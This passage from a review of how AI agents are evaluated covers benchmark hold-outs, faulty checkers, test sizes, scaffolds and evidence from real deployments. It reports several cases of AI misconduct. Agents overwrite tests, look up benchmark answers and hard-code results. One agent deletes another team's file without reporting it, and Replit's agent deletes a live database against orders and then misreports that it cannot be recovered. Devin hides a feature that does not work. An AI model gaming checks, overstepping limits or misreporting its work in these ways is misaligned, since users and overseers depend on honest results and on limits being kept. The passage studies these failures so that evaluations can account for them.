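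Kapoor, Stroebl and a larger team later built a shared system for measuring cost and accuracy together. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, costing about $40,000 in total. The most expensive model was on the cost-accuracy frontier for only one benchmark. Having a model reason for longer did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

### What each kind of benchmark should hold out

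An agent can also reach the frontier by exploiting the test. A suitable hold-out set helps prevent this. Kapoor and colleagues sorted the 17 benchmarks they reviewed into four levels of generality, each needing a different kind of hold-out set.

| Level of generality | Example | What the designers should not see | Benchmarks with a suitable hold-out, in place or planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed kind of problem | School maths questions | Other questions of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
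| One task under changing conditions | Booking flights | Changed conditions, such as a redesigned site | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one domain | Using the web | Entirely different tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Several domains | Using the web and controlling robots | A whole domain | 0 of 2 |

Many benchmarks had no clearly stated level, so some of this sorting is guesswork. WebArena could belong to either of the middle two levels. It had neither kind of hold-out, so its leaderboard could not reveal STeP's hand-written routines.

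Kapoor and colleagues also found ordinary mistakes in how developers had scored their agents. The STeP and LATS developers had both marked some failed tasks as solved and left out a few tasks. On WebArena, agents were more likely to fail posting tasks when they attempted them one after another, because the benchmark's copy of Reddit limits how often an agent can post.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports the clearest shortcut involving exemplars. The official code for τ-bench, the customer-service test, included an agent with exemplars in its prompt, and some of these were tasks from the benchmark. The leaderboard team noticed this only after paying for the runs, when they used a language model to search the records for odd behaviour, and they discarded the results. Exemplar dependence and benchmark overfitting would have produced the same high score here.

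### Faulty checkers

An agent that doesn't cheat can still get the wrong score if the program that checks its work is faulty. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, drew up a checklist based on two conditions. A task should be solvable only by an agent with the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, and the checker should accept a result only if the agent has completed the task. Seven of the ten popular benchmarks they examined violated the first condition, and seven violated the second.

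| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | The right response to an impossible request is to change nothing | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer, programming | The agent can overwrite the tests | 100% is possible without solving a task |
| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | The tests vary the numbers in the data but not its shape or layout | About 31 points too high |
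| WebArena | The checker accepts some answers padded with irrelevant text, and some empty ones | 1.4–5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one leading agent |

An agent that does nothing scored higher on τ-bench's airline tasks than an agent based on GPT-4o, which scored about 35%. The GPT-4o agent probably solved some tasks that require action, but its score alone doesn't show how much came from completed requests and how much from sensible refusals. This problem is much smaller in τ-bench's shop version, where only 6% of the tasks are impossible.

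SWE-Lancer stored its tests in a password-protected archive. The password stopped an agent from reading the files, but the agent could still list their names and replace them. It could therefore swap each test for one that only checks whether 1 equals 1.

WebArena's faults seem to run in both directions, because human judges had accepted far more of its agents' runs than the official checker did. Such errors don't simply cancel out. If an agent's true success rate is $s$, and the checker accepts a share $a$ of failures and rejects a share $b$ of successes, the measured rate is

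$$s(1-b) + (1-s)a.$$

With $a$ at 5% and $b$ at 10%, an agent that truly succeeds 30% of the time scores 30.5%, and one that truly succeeds 80% of the time scores 73%. Their ranking stays the same, but the gap between them shrinks from 50 points to 42.5.

A faulty checker is easy to fix for everyone at once, unlike an exemplar written for the wrong task. Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites. One check looked for a delay command in the database's log, so an agent could pass by writing the command anywhere, even where it never ran. Fixing the problems they found reduced overestimated scores by 33 percentage points.

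### Agents that cheat

An agent may also find a shortcut on its own during a run. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found eight cases in which an agent had looked up the benchmark's answers online. On coding and science tasks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their programs to pass the tests. NIST, the US standards agency, calls looking up the answers "solution contamination" because the agent uses information it wouldn't have in a realistic setting.

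Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios, with five repetitions of each variant. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) also reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and that the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it, which a checker that measured only free space would have recorded as a success.

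These rates don't measure the share of false passes on other benchmarks, because opportunities to cheat differ from test to test. Instructions also affect how often agents cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with over 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When the prompt stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that then saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. An earlier solution in the prompt seems to act as an exemplar here as well, and labelling it as wrong only partly prevents copying.

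Failures can also be misleading. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that on three benchmarks, agents met a technical obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed. Some of those failures may be due to the test set-up rather than the agent. The only way to separate such cases is to read the records of the agents' runs, and automatic readers miss some. For this reason, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds.

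### How many tasks a comparison needs

A test with too few tasks can't show which of two agents is better, even if its checker is sound. Suppose two agents attempt the same 500 tasks and get different results on 100 of them. The other 400 don't help to decide between the agents. If the agents are equally good, each should win about 50 of the 100, give or take 10. The higher-scoring agent therefore needs to win about 60 to 40, an overall lead of 4 percentage points, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

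Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, asked how soon a tester could stop running tasks and still reach the same verdict as the full benchmark. Huang took complete public results and revealed them one task at a time, in many orders. A partial run counted as sufficient if it covered every group of tasks, gave the wrong verdict at most 5% of the time, and left no more than a quarter of comparisons undecided.

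| Benchmark | Share of tasks needed to decide which agent scores higher |
|---|---|
| AppWorld, using apps through code | 15% |
| τ-bench | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | Not reached at 95% |

On SWE-bench Lite, the problem was too many undecided comparisons rather than wrong verdicts, because a one-task difference was enough to decide the winner on the full benchmark. The required share fell when Huang instead asked whether one agent led by more than 5 or 10 points. But the full benchmark is itself only a sample of possible tasks, so matching its verdict doesn't prove that the winner would also do better on new ones.

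*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It proposes using only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, because tasks that almost all agents pass or fail do little to show which agents are better. This reduced the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. The best selection methods still ranked about 90% of agent pairs correctly when the new agents used a scaffold that was not used to select the tasks. They were much worse at predicting an agent's score. The two studies are compatible, because a 10% error rate would fail Huang's standard, and most errors are probably between agents with similar scores.

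Much of the interest in smaller tests comes from the cost of running full ones. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, list costs of $715 to $935 for running a leading model once through SWE-bench Verified. Their method stops a run when its outcome looks predictable, for example when an agent keeps making the same edit and getting the same error. It cut the number of steps on that benchmark by 26% and barely changed the ranking.

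### Simple loops and elaborate scaffolds

The re-run of HumanEval compared scaffolds from 2023 and 2024 on short problems. Far more work has gone into commercial coding scaffolds, which are used for longer tasks. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether this extra work lets agents complete longer tasks.

METR normally uses two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. Triframe first prompts the model for advice, then generates several possible actions, has the model compare them, and carries out the best one. Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, with better tools for editing files. Claude Code can start extra agents to search code or plan. Both commercial scaffolds have much longer instructions, and their makers tuned them for their own models.

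| Model | METR's scaffold | Commercial scaffold | How often the commercial scaffold came out ahead in resampled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 14.5% |

The first result is practically a tie. The second favors Triframe, but the difference isn't statistically significant. Claude Code might have needed more tokens than ReAct to do its best, so METR repeated that test with a limit of 32 million tokens instead of 8 million, but the time horizon barely changed.

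The comparison may slightly favour METR's scaffolds. In preliminary tests, Opus 4.5 had done better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so each commercial scaffold was compared with the better of the two for its model. Commercial scaffolds are also designed for use with a user present. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more work, although nobody was there to reply. In one run with Claude Code, Opus 4.5 followed a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

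Results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 suggest that the scaffold matters less for some models than for others. Wizwand, a site that collects published scores, lists scores for four models with both Claude Code and a scaffold called Terminus.

| Model | Terminus | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 59.3% | 57.9% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 56.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 46.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 41.0% | 32.8% |

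Changing the scaffold barely changed the scores of the two stronger models, but it shifted those of the two weaker ones by 7 or 8 points, in opposite directions. Changing the model while keeping the scaffold changed scores by up to 25 points. With only 89 tasks in the benchmark, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

The best evidence for an elaborate scaffold comes from CORE-Bench Hard, whose 45 tasks require an agent to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code. The leaderboard team had tested Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent, a scaffold built for this benchmark. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Nicholas Carlini then told the team that the same model did much better with Claude Code. The team spent three days checking this, corrected some grading errors by hand, and declared the benchmark solved.

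The Holistic Agent Leaderboard reports a 77.8% success rate for Opus 4.5 with the Claude Code scaffold, at a cost of $87. The older Opus 4.1 got only 42.2% with the same scaffold and cost $332. The scaffold therefore didn't make up for a weaker model, but an unsuitable scaffold had kept the stronger model's score far below what it could achieve.

With Opus 4.5, Claude Code tied with ReAct in METR's comparison but scored much higher than CORE-Agent on CORE-Bench. The difference must come from the tasks or from the scaffolds Claude Code was compared with. CORE-Agent dates from 2024, and instructions written for older models may have lowered Opus 4.5's score. ReAct leaves more decisions to the model and may remain effective longer as models improve. Devstral-2's much higher score in a minimal scaffold would fit this explanation, though neither comparison tests it directly.

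Specialised scaffolds can still be worth building. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, CORE-Agent beat a general-purpose scaffold in 9 of 12 comparisons, and a specialised coding scaffold beat the same general-purpose one in 11 of 12 on a set of software issues. The general-purpose scaffold cost less in 20 of the 24. A company that runs one kind of task thousands of times might pay more for the extra accuracy, but it would have to repeat the comparison whenever it changed models, because the better scaffold can depend on the model. On live websites, Claude models did better with Browser Use and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct.

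## Evidence from agents in use

Evidence from actual use can reveal drawbacks that benchmarks leave out, such as the time people spend checking an agent's work, but what it can show depends on how researchers collected it. Surveys can show how organisations use agents. They can't show how often agents fail, because teams that gave up rarely answer. Randomised trials can measure the effect on working time, but only for the people and tasks in the trial. Tests on paid projects can show how often the work is good enough for a client. Case reports can explain why an agent succeeded or failed, but they can't show how typical the result was.

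### What teams with working agents report

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Their main results come from the interviews and from 86 survey respondents whose agents were in production or a pilot. The agents' tasks included preparing requests for insurance approval, helping sales staff and handling software incidents.

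| Finding | Share | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes at most ten steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 survey respondents |
| The agent takes fewer than five steps | 47% | The same 60 |
| The team prompts an existing model without training it further | 70% | 20 interviewed teams |
| People write the prompts, sometimes with a model's help | 79% | 53 survey respondents |
| People check the results | 74% | 31 survey respondents |
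| A language model checks the results | 52% | The same 31 |
| The team has no benchmark for its agent | 75% | 20 interviewed teams |

Some of these groups are small. In the group of 20 teams, 70% rely on prompting, but the true share could be anywhere from 48% to 85% even if the sample were random. It wasn't, because Pan and colleagues found their respondents through events for agent builders and their own professional networks.

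Prompting without further training was apparently still the usual method in 2025, and one team had written its own version of ReAct. But few of the agents resembled AutoGPT. In 16 of the 20 cases covered by interviews, people had set the sequence of tasks in advance. The insurance agent, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, then checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model controls only how each task is done. Short runs also limit how much errors can add up.

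Many teams were satisfied with the results. Interviewees said that agents taking several minutes per task were still about ten times faster than people. Only 39% of survey respondents had compared their agent with existing software or human work. Of those, 83% preferred the agent, though one would expect that from people who went on to deploy one.

Companies that sell or use agents, including Amazon, Google, IBM and SAP, helped fund the study, and some of the researchers work for IBM or the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. These companies benefit if agents look useful. The study's emphasis on short runs and human checking doesn't obviously help them, so it is more credible than the reported gains in speed.

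### Trials with software developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR of whether AI tools save experienced developers time. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Most developers used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, so the trial tested AI assistance more than agents working alone.

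Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

In its follow-up, METR (2026) recruited ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks starting in August 2025.

| Developers | Estimated change in time with AI | 95% interval |
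|---|---|---|
| Original trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither of the newer results rules out zero effect. METR thinks AI probably saved developers more time by early 2026 than these figures suggest, because many developers no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants kept certain tasks out of the trial. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

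Leaving out such tasks could hide a large saving. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and two like the ones that participant described. All ten take 80 hours by hand and 44 hours with AI, a saving of 45%. If the developer submits only the eight ordinary tasks, the trial finds no saving. METR thinks the bias was limited, since most developers and tasks were unaffected. Lower pay may also have put some people off, and developers who worked on something else while an agent was running found it hard to record their time.

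The same problem may have affected the original trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back large, open-ended tasks, and also tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's own estimates. METR (2026) reported in May that survey respondents put their median speed-up at 3 times and the increase in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times. Value can rise less than speed if people spend the extra time on less important work. Developers in the original trial thought they had taken 20% less time than usual when they had taken 19% more, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If survey respondents made the same error, a reported threefold speed-up would actually be twofold. METR's staff, who knew about this error, reported the smallest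 gains in value of any group.

### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can complete whole jobs, using projects from freelance platforms in fields including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Each project comes with the client's brief, any input files and the work of a paid professional. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

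The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. In the table, the later results up to Fable 5 come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the newest come from Scale Labs, whose parent company created the index with the center.

| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent at release | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
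| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |

The percentages are consistent with a set of 240 projects, so the top two models differ by a single project, and the top score has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way. The rise from 2.5% is far too large to be due to chance.

Better models may not explain all of the improvement, because the scaffolds improved too. From GPT-5.5 onwards, the agents could use more than 30 professional programs on a virtual computer and spend up to 24 hours on a project. A second agent also reviewed the work like a demanding client and sent it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety found that this review helped, whereas GPT-4 had done worse on the Game of 24 when it criticised its own answers. This is probably because the reviewing agent opens the files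 and takes screenshots, so it has evidence that the first agent may have overlooked.

An agent's work can look better than it is. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. An evaluator would notice this only by opening the 3D file. When the center tried using an AI judge instead of people, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human evaluators. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

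Projects that took professionals longer were not harder for the agents, so METR's time horizons don't apply to this kind of work. Agents could not do some jobs that are quick for professionals, such as transcribing music, but finished some long coding jobs in minutes.

The automation rate also doesn't measure usefulness, since a design that needs half an hour of corrections counts as a failure even if it saves the client a day. Hong (2026) used a similarly high bar in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee. The Center for AI Safety warns about the dangers of AI, and Scale sells data and testing to AI companies, so both benefit from attention to the index. Its comparison with professionals' work at least gives readers a concrete standard.

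### Devin's launch and the outside tests

The start-up Cognition launched its coding agent Devin in March 2024. A video showed Devin completing a paid job from the freelance site Upwork on its own. Cognition also reported that Devin resolved 13.86% of the software issues in SWE-bench, about three times as many as earlier systems.

In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) describe 20 tasks they gave Devin at the research company Answer.AI. Three succeeded, 14 failed and three were inconclusive. In one success, Devin copied data from the note-taking service Notion into a Google spreadsheet. This took about an hour but only a few minutes of a person's time. In another, Whitaker instructed Devin from a phone to build a tool that tracks the past positions of planets, and it did so. The third produced research notes that were useful, although some of their code was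 wrong.

The team couldn't predict which tasks Devin would complete, and Devin failed at some that resembled its early successes. Whitaker wrote that the tasks it could do were "so small and well-defined that I may as well do them myself".

An engineer at Liquid AI got a similar result in *Testing Devin* (2024). Devin fully completed one of ten tasks and partly completed another, at a total cost of $212. The task it fully completed was the simplest, and the engineer could use the code without changes.

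Devin succeeded at three of Answer.AI's 20 tasks, or 15%, with a 95% interval of 5% to 36%. This is close to Cognition's SWE-bench result, though the tasks were different and Devin may have improved since its launch. The benchmark score gave a better idea of what to expect than the video did. Several of Answer.AI's tasks involved its own programming tools, which are less common than the software in many benchmarks.

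Cognition later reported that customers accepted Devin's code changes twice as often as a year earlier. The company benefits from this claim, and part of the increase may come from customers learning which tasks to give Devin. But a large improvement in Devin is plausible, given how much the underlying models improved over the same period.

### A shop and a deleted database

In spring 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent looked for suppliers, set prices and chatted with customers, while people stocked the shelves. It found sellers of unusual products, followed a suggestion to offer advance orders, and refused requests for dangerous goods.

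But the agent was bad at making money, and the shop ended the month with a loss. It did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts when customers asked, and told some customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

Anthropic reported in December 2025 that in a second phase, with newer models and better tools, the shop mostly made a profit. It credited much of the improvement to procedures, such as making the agent check prices and delivery times before it answered a customer. Anthropic gains from showing that its models are improving, but it had also published the earlier losses. Most of the customers were employees who enjoyed testing the agent, so an ordinary shop might have had fewer people trying to get discounts.

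The best-known failure of a coding agent happened in July 2025, when Replit's agent deleted the live database of an app that the investor Jason Lemkin was building with it. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes without permission. After the deletion, the agent reported that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin restored it.

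Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would keep development databases separate from live ones. This is a stronger safeguard than an instruction in the prompt, which only makes a forbidden action less likely. An agent can't delete a live database it has no access to. Several of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had already limited their agents in this way. One agent could write reports about faults but not change the running system.

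Lemkin's case became known because it was dramatic, and nobody knows how many similar projects went smoothly. It does show that one failure can outweigh the benefits of many successes.

### Why ordinary work is harder

Ordinary requests often contain mistakes or leave something out. Answer.AI asked Devin to run several applications in a single deployment on the hosting service Railway, which doesn't support this. Devin spent more than a day trying and made up features. The team also asked it to find a fault in a script, but the cause was elsewhere, and Devin never suggested looking beyond the script. A good colleague would probably have questioned both requests.

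Agents also need access to other people's systems. Devin finished the Notion task only because a person followed its directions to set up Google credentials. In five of the 20 cases Pan and colleagues studied, older software and existing security rules restricted what the agent could do. A stronger model can't remove such restrictions, and the Replit case is a reason to keep some of them.

The systems around an agent and the model inside it also change. One team in Pan and colleagues' interviews kept old models running alongside new ones because upgrades broke its agent. The team had fitted its prompts and scaffold to the old model's behavior, so the newer model performed worse with them. Fine-tuning makes this problem worse, since a team may have to repeat the training for each new model. Several teams gave this as a reason to prefer prompting.

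An agent may also hit an obstacle and not report it. Devin once produced a sample website with a custom colour theme that seemed to work. When the user tried to change the theme, they found that it had no effect and that the colours came from the default settings. If Devin had failed openly, the user could have moved on immediately.

**The cost of checking.** Suppose that a job takes $h$ minutes by hand. With an agent, the user spends $s$ minutes explaining the job and $v$ minutes checking the result, and the agent succeeds with probability $q$. If the user does the job by hand after a failure, the expected time is

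$$s + v + (1-q)h.$$

This is less than $h$ only if

$$q > \frac{s+v}{h}.$$

Giving a 90-minute job to an agent that succeeds 15% of the time saves time on average only if explaining the job and checking the result take less than 13.5 minutes in total. At an 80% success rate, the limit is 72 minutes. Small jobs leave little time to save, which is Whitaker's complaint about Devin.

The formula assumes that the user recognises a failure and gives up on it at once. In practice, people often try to fix the work. One member of the Answer.AI team spent several hours on Devin's attempts at a feature, then wrote the feature by hand in about 90 minutes. The team preferred Cursor, where they could correct the model after each small step.

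### Rebuilding the source code of video games

Agents can work much longer without supervision if a program can check their results. The clearest example from 2026 is matching decompilation, which means reconstructing the source code of a finished program. The agent compiles its code into machine code with the original compiler and settings, and a program compares the result with the original. If every byte is the same, the reconstructed part does exactly what the original did.

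Decompiling a video game used to take teams of volunteers years. Koebler (2026) reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that by October 2026 AI had made the work so easy that one hobbyist community shut down. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* describes a series of major advances on games such as *GoldenEye 007* and *Halo*, and attributes them largely to the automatic check. It also credits better tools and the volunteers, who had often spent five or six years on a game before agents took over the last part.

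*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes in detail one such project, the three-month reconstruction of a 2009 shooting game. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild* identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*. In the first month, three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it. They reconstructed about 80% of the game, and this version started, showed its menu and loaded maps.

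Much of the code was wrong, although the result looked like a success. The agents had invented some of the game's logic and left out parts they treated as unnecessary. They had also replaced a simple way of reading settings with a far slower one. The reviewing agent missed many of these problems because the team had never defined what counted as correct. The team also wanted to modernise the game, so some differences from the original were intentional. When an agent explained a change in a comment, the reviewing agent tended to accept the explanation without comparing the code with the original.

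Heumann and the other developers then added an automatic check so the agents could see whether each function, a small unit of code, matched the original. They also put off modernising the game. Tom's Hardware reports that the agents at first tried to cheat the check, but the project eventually reconstructed 99% of the functions, with 83% matching the original byte for byte. Some of the functions that don't match may still work correctly, since different machine code can do the same thing. Heumann described the game as fully playable.

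The check was not the only change, so we can't tell exactly how much it contributed. The choice of scaffold barely mattered, but prompting still did. The agents tended to lose focus, for example by moving to another function before finishing the current one, so the team used a timer to prompt them every hour to reread a document with the project's goals and rules. Heumann found that this worked well until the end. The team also shortened the agents' records earlier than usual, because details of finished functions were no longer useful.

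Heumann estimated that the hobby project used 600 to 700 billion tokens. The tokens cost about €1,200 with subscriptions, but would have cost at least $200,000 without them. At full price, this might still cost a company less than a team of programmers.

Agents can also make progress on decompiling a game without years of earlier human work. *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* describes how a developer used Claude Code to reconstruct 51% of *Klonoa: Empire of Dreams*, a 2001 Game Boy Advance game. The developer's AI system had earlier matched 74% of the functions in a benchmark. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the game has unusually large functions and the project was still at an early stage.

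The same approach works for other old software if a program can compare the old version's output with the new version's. TechSpot gives the example of the overnight jobs that banks run to process transactions. But most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no fast automatic check. If the insurance agent makes a mistake, for instance, the team may find out only when a patient's approval is delayed or someone loses money.
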